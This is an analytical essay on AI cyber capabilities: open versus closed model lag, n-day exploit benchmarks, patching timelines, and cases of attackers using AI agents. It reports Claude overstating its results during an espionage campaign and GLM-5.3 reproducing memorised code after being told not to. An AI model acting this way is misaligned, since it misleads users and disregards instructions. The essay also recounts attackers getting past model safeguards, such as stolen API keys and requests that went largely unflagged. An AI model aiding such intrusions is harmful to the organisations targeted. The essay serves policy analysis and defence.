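AISI matched the two open models it tested to closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed large gains. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar gains. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which followed in August, was the first serious test of whether they would.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August is April, so on this estimate GLM-5.3 had roughly repeated the jump. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI. It might therefore play down a Chinese model's ability or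 play up its danger, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's view twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They argued that defenders had lost their head start because models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". One of their main pieces of evidence was ExploitBench, the test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It tests the exploitation of n-days, since the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine with the published fix and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

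Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, the standard error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 410 attempts presumably consist of ten at each of the 41 flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw once will often do it again.

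In an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview did so on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 all scored zero. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few successes. A model with a 2% chance on each task would score zero about 13% of the time.

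The researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another test, they gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. These cases are much closer to a real attack than a benchmark is, but they are selected successes, and an expert may accomplish much more in 20 minutes than a beginner would.

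Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells closed models, is preparing to go public and wants rules that would bind developers like Z.ai. It therefore had no reason to elicit GLM-5.3's abilities poorly, which is a common source of error, but it did have a reason to choose tests on which the model looked dangerous. However, the result is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, because it makes the company's own restricted models look less special.

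Z.ai reported a partial-credit score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. However, the two organisations ran the test separately, and Z.ai benefits from a high score.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate assessments. Because the scenarios were not identical, these results don't give an exact measure of the gap, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

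GLM-5.3 therefore looks much further behind on long attacks than on building a single exploit, as one would expect, since errors compound over many steps. Irregular first saw a similar progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 now matches GPT-5.2, it is about eight months behind on such attacks, though Irregular did not publish a figure. Irregular profits from concern about AI security, but it does not sell a competing model, and its result is less alarming than Anthropic's.

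In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can compare it with the altered version and spot the change. This doesn't help it find a real zero-day, because the memorized code contains the flaw too. In another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to.

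These tests measured how well models find flaws, so the memorised code doesn't cast doubt on the three completed attacks. But it is a reason to distrust high scores on any test that hides new flaws in familiar software. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code in the same way, so it probably affects the lag less than it affects the scores.

### Why Epoch's estimate is longer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many cyber tests into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. Epoch later estimated that GLM-5.3 lags closed models by six to seven months. That is at the top of AISI's range, even though GLM-5.3 is stronger than either model AISI tested. Six to seven months before August is January or February, so the estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before the April jump.

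The jump itself may explain much or even all of the difference between CAISI's four months and Epoch's six to seven, although their choice of tests probably matters too. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best closed model scored 40 in February and 70 in April, and that an open model scores 60 in August. It is reasonable to measure the lag either from the February model, which the open model has clearly overtaken, or from the April model, the earliest closed model that did at least as well. The first method gives a lag of six months and the second gives four.

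Z.ai's own figures show how much the measured lag can depend on the test. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so that would be a lag of about two months. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up. Nobody had independently verified these numbers when Z.ai published them. But they fit the earlier evidence that open models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and an index that gives more weight to exploitation will produce a longer lag.

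Easy tests can also hide a lag. If two models both score close to the maximum, a tester may treat them as equal when one is much better. Epoch AI says this happened with many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Newer, harder tests have since shown the difference.

It is too early to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber capability fell between 2025 and 2026, but on Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from an earlier estimate of three. That index doesn't measure cyber capability specifically, and a one-month difference between two averages is small. Planners should probably allow for a lag of anywhere from four to seven months, and a shorter one for finding flaws.

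### Competitors with closed models catch up sooner

Rival closed models can follow much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and GPT-5.5 appeared later that month. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. It also became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

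They were not equal at everything. CAISI's results for the two models point in opposite directions:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 65.6% | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 57.2% | 40.7% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.5 did somewhat better on the puzzles, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview did much better at building exploits. Anthropic says that no public exploit test was hard enough to measure the model when it was released. It says Mythos Preview later beat every other model on three harder tests. Anthropic helped run those tests and had developed one of them, but CAISI's ExploitBench result supports this finding. OpenAI took a little longer to close the gap in exploit building. By 23 June, an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks,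 according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

This limits what one developer can achieve by withholding a model. Within weeks, an attacker without access to Mythos Preview could sign up for a hosted model that was about as good at most cyber tasks, though they would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. An open-weight model of the same ability removes even those obstacles, so the longer lag matters more for judging access restriction as a whole. Because of the shorter lag, Anthropic's safeguards do little to prevent attacks if OpenAI's are weak, and vice versa.

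### Why open models catch up at all

A developer that arrives second has an easier job, even when the first keeps its model's parameters secret. It knows the capability is achievable, so it doesn't risk spending money on an impossible goal. It can also read published research and study competitors' open-weight models. Chips and training methods improve too, so reaching a fixed level of capability generally costs less each year.

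GLM-5.3 shows how little a developer may need to change to improve a model. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier. Z.ai credits all the gains to further training of that base, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws.

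Security work suits this method because a computer can often check the result, such as whether an exploit takes control of a test program, without an expert grading each attempt. Publicly known flaws and their fixes also provide plenty of practice material. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, and Z.ai claims 54.4% for its successor. Even if Z.ai's figure is somewhat too high, the gain is very large for two months. The next jump in open-weight capability may therefore come without the months of warning that a new base model would give.

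Distillation can speed up the process further. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets worked examples of tasks that its own model can't yet do. Copying alone would probably leave the new model somewhat weaker than the original, but the developer can then add its own training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2's base. Restricting access to the stronger model makes distillation harder, although generally available models from the same company may be nearly as useful.

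Several things could lengthen the lag. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to build a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months later, so the shortage evidently did not prevent a large improvement in cyber skills. The shortage could matter more if the next advance in closed models comes from much larger training runs, because further training of an old base model might not reproduce that advance. Tighter limits on overseas computing and on distillation could also lengthen the lag.

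The lag also depends on whether developers publish their weights. If a Chinese laboratory matches the best American model in four months but keeps the weights private, the open-weight lag keeps growing even though the laboratory's progress hasn't slowed. Alibaba's launch of its newest flagship without weights is an early example. Only a few developers release open-weight models near the frontier, so one or two such decisions could add months to the lag. But a release from just one developer is enough to shorten it, and a developer that wants to win customers from closed models has a good reason to publish.

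### The best closed models move on

Each of these comparisons is between an open model and an older closed one. By the time GLM-5.3 drew close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which was well ahead of both. On long attacks, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. An attacker with GLM-5.3 may therefore have had roughly the capability that the restriction withheld in April, but not the capability it withheld in August or September.

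The restriction gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which closed models improve. In June, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on both AISI's short tasks and CAISI's index, yet Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, because closed models had recently improved so quickly. If closed models improve faster and the lag stays at four months, the gap will grow.

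This is a strong reply to the claim that open models have made restriction pointless, but its strength depends on the target. An attacker who wants to break into machines that haven't installed last month's browser update doesn't need the best model. GLM-5.3-Flash was apparently good enough, at a cost of $20.40, and Mythos 5 makes those machines safer only if somebody uses it to protect them. The current gap matters more for new flaws in well-maintained software, where defenders may already have found whatever an older model can find.

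An essay at Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and it calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Such models probably will spread if open-weight developers keep catching up and somebody keeps publishing the weights, but that doesn't make a delay worthless. It may also take a good while after the weights are first released before the models can run on a desktop computer. Tom's Hardware notes that running a modified copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power, so an attacker who downloads the model on the day of its release may still need to rent or buy specialised hardware to use it.

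## What defenders do with the time gained

A restriction that lasts only a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use those months well. This argument for buying time rests on four premises:

1. Defenders get the capability before attackers do.
2. They find the flaws that attackers would later find.
3. Somebody writes fixes for those flaws.
4. Users install the fixes before an open model catches up.

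All four have to hold for the same flaw.

### Adaptation buffers and differential access

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, so societies should also prepare for the harm those systems could do. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) called the time available for this preparation the *adaptation buffer*, which runs from when people can foresee a dangerous capability to when it is widely available.

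Toner expects every such buffer to end, because any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to match. A government can monitor the few computing clusters that train the best models, but to keep everyone from obtaining a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, it would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more people. She therefore favours limited delays, during which governments and companies strengthen their defences. She accepts that the time may be too short, or that infrastructure operators may find it too hard to change their practices.

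*Differential access* means deciding who can use a powerful model so that defenders benefit more than attackers, as Project Glasswing tries to do. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that many critical defenders lack the expertise and resources to use such models well. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that early access helps only if defenders can also prioritise and fix flaws quickly. Otherwise attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

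### Finding the flaws first

Anthropic gave Glasswing's launch partners Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, so the partners had a head start of a little over four months. Organisations that joined in June had two or three months.

By 22 May, about 50 of the partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no figures for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed, or how many machines had received the fixes.

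Attackers would probably have found some of the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, say that a number of flaws found by AI tools were later found independently by other researchers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more sceptical about how much these flaws matter. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. It treats this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings, but a successful head start would produce the same result, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before anyone used them. The rate also isn't unusually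 low. Hackaday notes that about 95,000 CVEs have been assigned this year, and only around 200 of them are on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. VulnCheck uses its own list, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

### Getting fixes written

The best public figures on fixing vulnerabilities cover open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. By late May, reviewers, mostly outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

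The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Anthropic, partly through a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026). The later figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, as analysed in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

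| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

On the November figures, maintainers have fixed 0.6% of the suspected flaws and 4% of those reported to them. Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, considers this a staggering failure, but both percentages understate the maintainers' progress. Nobody has yet checked most of the suspected flaws, and more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September. The ledger also misses some fixes. Garrity pointed out in September that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202.

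It is fairer to count only the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes were for these flaws, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them after three and a half months. The true share could be higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, or lower, because some of the fixes were probably for flaws reported later. Either way, most of these flaws seem to have been unfixed when GLM-5.3 appeared.

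Defenders are short of people to review and fix flaws. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic is short of reviewers too, and by October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Many volunteers also seem likely to miss the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will set for serious flaws from January.

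In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends reports to maintainers who ask for them, without a person checking them first. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), testers judged 97 serious findings from an early version and found 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one wrong.

Maintainers' experience has varied. According to VulnCheck, developers of the data transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Yet curl's maintainer credits the scanner with helping to find one of the project's most serious flaws in years, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Only two of the 74 reports about the encryption library wolfSSL were false.

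Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Overrating wastes maintainers' scarce time because they use severity to decide what to fix first.

Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source code. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, after averaging around 100 a month last year. But commercial products often contain open-source code, so the shortage of volunteers to maintain it affects companies too.

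AI can also write the fixes. Canonical, which makes the operating system Ubuntu, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them, as Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports. This saves time, but customers have to do some of the testing themselves.

### How a published fix helps attackers

During the patch gap, attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before releasing the version that contains them, and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). If a program's source code is private, attackers can still compare its old and new versions once the update is out.

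Turning a fix into an exploit used to take scarce experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could turn fixes into exploits.

Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two with its safeguards switched off. Given 21 Windows fixes, Mythos Preview was the only model to build exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. It built eight, at an average cost of about $2,000.

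This is good evidence that withholding Mythos Preview gave users some protection during the patch gap. The typical Firefox fix in the test had been public for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users. That was ample time for an attacker with Mythos Preview, but left much less margin for one without it. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test open-weight models. They also made the Firefox task easier than a real attack by giving the model each fix and testing one component outside the browser.

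By autumn, an open-weight model could attack the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 had only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model had to identify which changes were security fixes. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have let the attacker read files on a user's computer if the user simply opened a web page. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

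The $1,000 figure excludes much of the work. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this, so the experiment probably overstates what an unskilled person could do immediately. But an attacker only has to do the preparation once, and Mozilla now releases a new version of Firefox every week.

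The same approach failed against Chrome after another $100,000 or so, which was similar to the whole Firefox budget. This suggests that Chrome was considerably harder to attack with this method. The whole budget is a fairer comparison than the cost of a single Firefox attack, which was a hundredth of the Chrome spending. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

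The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 found it again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. But Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, and Firefox still contained a serious one that an open model could find repeatedly. This is a difficulty for the argument that restricting access gives defenders time to fix flaws.

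Epoch AI's researchers recommend that software makers:

- keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship
- move fixes from test versions to general release more quickly
- avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws
- assume that attackers will use any published fix against the current version

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If a fix becomes public just after one release, attackers working at the speed of Epoch AI's tests would still have about five days to exploit the flaw before the next release. Keeping fixes private would close this gap, but that may be hard for open-source projects that develop in public. Secrecy also protects users only until the update comes out, as the Windows results show. Google and Mandiant have found at least one real operation that turns newly released patches into attacks without human help, according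 to Help Net Security.

### Getting fixes installed

Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' computers automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. It forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast by current standards, but Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device received the update.

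More fixes also mean more work for the administrators who test and deploy them. In October, Microsoft released over 1,400 in a single batch. Administrators can install the most urgent fixes first, but the usual guides to urgency may be out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them and built a full exploit for one. CISA's list of exploited flaws is a more reliable guide to what attackers use, but it includes a flaw only after somebody has exploited it.

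Some fixes have to reach many copies of the same software. A serious flaw in Java became public in November, and companies had to replace Java wherever it was installed, including inside containers (self-contained bundles of software). Hackaday notes that the usual scanners for outdated components don't detect the flaw.

Other systems can't be updated quickly. Industrial controls and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the manufacturer can change, so a hospital scanner may receive no updates during a seven-month delay. Updates to routers and phones often take weeks or months, which particularly worries Epoch AI's researchers. Some connected devices stay in use for 20 years. SonicWall now tells customers to replace some of its old firewalls immediately.

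Owners of such systems can use the time for measures that don't depend on patches. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings on networks, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs. Toner suggests training infrastructure operators and planning how to recover from a major attack.

Developers can also reduce how much code an attacker can reach, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. After Anthropic examined OpenSSH in this way, its developers put about 20% of the code out of reach of users who have not logged in, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. This seems a better use of a short delay than adding reports to a backlog that maintainers can't clear.

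### What four or seven months could achieve

One way to estimate the value of a delay is to ask how many of the flaws that attackers could find will be closed when it ends:

share closed = share found × share fixed × share installed

The share fixed is the proportion of flaws found by defenders that have been fixed, and the share installed is the proportion of machines that have the fix. The table uses lags of four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's estimate. All the inputs are assumptions. The 25% for a volunteer-run library after four months roughly follows the reports from May, and the 95% installation rate for a browser assumes the browser updates itself.

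| Software and lag | Found | Fixed | Installed | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 4 months | 60% | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| Browser, 7 months | 80% | 95% | 95% | 72% |
| Volunteer-run library, 4 months | 60% | 25% | 60% | 9% |
| Volunteer-run library, 7 months | 80% | 40% | 70% | 22% |
| Hospital device, 4 months | 60% | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| Hospital device, 7 months | 80% | 70% | 20% | 11% |

Defenders must find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and the step with the lowest completion rate most limits the share of flaws they close. For the library, that step is fixing. With four months, finding every flaw would raise the share closed from 9% to only 15%, whereas fixing every flaw that defenders had found would raise it to 36%. The limiting step is installation for the hospital device and finding flaws for the browser.

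On these assumptions, doubling the library's share of fixes from 25% to 50% would close 18% of its flaws after four months, almost as many as three more months of delay would. Paying maintainers may therefore protect users more cheaply than enforcing a stricter restriction, and it would keep helping after the restriction stopped working.

The share of flaws closed overstates how safe defenders are, because an attacker doesn't need every flaw. If a browser had 20 exploitable flaws, closing 54% of them would leave about nine open on a typical machine.

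The problem is worse for the hospital device. After four months, 36% of its flaws have published fixes, but nine in ten devices don't have them installed. Attackers with an open model can use the fixes to learn about flaws they might otherwise never have found. Defenders' search for flaws could therefore do more harm than good for the unpatched devices, unless attackers would have found the same flaws anyway.

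### Open models as a defensive tool

Supporters of open models reply that when an open release ends defenders' head start, it also gives every defender a better tool. Even Fasano and colleagues, who warn about GLM-5.3, accept that its capabilities can benefit people securing their own systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that look for vulnerabilities in code. It also reports a claim by Hugging Face's Delangue that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated.

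Delangue has a point in cases where one fix protects many users, and organisations without vetted access can also use open models, as Hugging Face did. But the models' proven strength is finding flaws, which is not what holds back the library or the hospital device. The models would help the library more if they could write fixes that maintainers trusted enough to accept with little review.

A maintainer who downloaded GLM-5.3 on the day of its release had no head start on attackers and still had to find each flaw, fix it and wait for users to update. Glasswing's launch partners had started that work four months earlier.

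## Which attackers a restriction stops

To attack an unpatched hospital scanner, someone needs a model, a harness, the expertise to direct them, infrastructure such as servers and stolen passwords, and the willingness to risk arrest or retaliation. These can partly replace one another. For example, a strong model can supply expertise that a beginner lacks. A restriction therefore matters most to attackers who have no other way to get what the model would have given them.

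Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggested in 2025 that attackers adopt AI for different reasons. Criminals want to cut costs, criminals and states both want to attack more targets at once, and beginners want tools that hide the technical details. All of them prefer tools that help them avoid detection.

The table gives a rough judgement for four classes of attacker, based on the cases below. The classes overlap, because a criminal may work for a state and a student may have professional skills.

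| Attacker | Scarcest part | Likely effect of restricting the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Expertise | Far fewer new exploits, but ordinary break-ins continue |
| Criminal group | Expertise, in the form of skilled operators' time | Little change where stolen passwords are enough |
| Well-funded criminal enterprise | A model that can build new exploits | Higher costs, because it can hire specialists or buy exploits instead |
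| State service | Willingness to act, and operators' time | Little change for a priority target, perhaps fewer targets overall |

Infrastructure is not the scarcest part for any of them, mainly because attackers steal so much of it.

### Novices and criminals

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a novice who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research received a copy of his working files from a hacked server he was using to launch attacks. His instructions were often vague, but Claude worked out what to look for, wrote the code and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten of his requests, and he still got the help he wanted.

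Both models were on general sale, so withholding a stronger one could not have stopped the attacker. Uren believes the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. That is plausible for such simple break-ins, but it is Uren's estimate, not a test result. Restricting Mythos Preview would have denied the attacker other capabilities, such as turning Windows fixes into working exploits.

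Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites, and stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. The operation ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a hosted model, so the provider saw the activity under the names of legitimate customers. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, but this attacker also built custom tools, and it is unclear how much they could have done without AI.

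The same report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one breach, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software company. Most of these intrusions began with stolen credentials, so a model that excels at building exploits would have added little. AI mainly saved the affiliates labour, with agents doing nearly all the work in one of the thefts.

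Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about attacks between May and August. The security company CrowdStrike found two groups with sophisticated harnesses and two with less technical skill. The less skilled groups still compromised several targets each, which suggests that a good harness helps but attackers can compromise many victims without one.

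Evidence about well-funded criminal enterprises is thin. The closest case in Anthropic's report is a Russian-speaking criminal operation that demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million after one theft. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed, though it is describing the success of its own defences. The case is still some of the best evidence that restrictions constrain criminals, because a group with proven skills wanted the better model badly enough to try to steal access to it.

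Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The restrictions may have worked, attackers may have managed well enough with weaker models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### State services

Intelligence services have long had the expertise that AI offers to beginners. According to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, CrowdStrike observed China-linked groups exploiting flaws two to six days after disclosure. CrowdStrike has high confidence that such groups keep dedicated resources for this work. Access to a restricted model might save them a few days per flaw, but they can already exploit flaws without it.

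Fear of retaliation often holds states back. A state that could disrupt another country's power grid may refrain for this reason, and restricting a model doesn't change that fear. Espionage carries less risk, so it is more likely to be limited by skilled operators' time. The two best-documented cases involving states are both espionage campaigns in which AI saved operators time.

Anthropic detected the first in September 2025. A group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers combined the hosted model with mostly open-source security tools and a custom harness that divided the work into small tasks and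 tracked the results.

Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Claude also overstated its results, claiming to have credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

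Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). But Anthropic's report does not give its evidence for this, so outsiders must rely on the company's judgement. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over ten days. Claude Code was generally available, so account bans were the only restriction that mattered, and they came after some intrusions had succeeded.

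The second case shows that a state-linked group can also use a model that no American provider controls. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that ran mainly on DeepSeek. The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used a ready-made open-source harness called ARTEX. Over 11 days from 17 October, it used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

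The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports 140 compromised targets, but according to *Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), that figure combines confirmed cases with others in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, made the attribution, and *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that no government or victim has been cited as confirming it.

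Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) notes that the group's methods were familiar. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents authentication keys that came from a 2022 data export and had probably never been replaced by the victim. The agents mainly added speed. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a person typically typed up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A human operator still stepped in at decision points.

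CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda use AI tools for the first time, and the group attacked a wider range of industries than before. Restricting Mythos Preview evidently did not prevent that expansion. The restriction may have kept the group away from better-defended targets, but the public findings can't show what the group would have done with a stronger model.

The case also doesn't prove that the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells a hosted service, and CrowdStrike describes the second model in the campaign as another commercial one. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests, and access restriction would have failed for lack of enforcement, not because the weights were public.

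### Does building a harness take too much skill?

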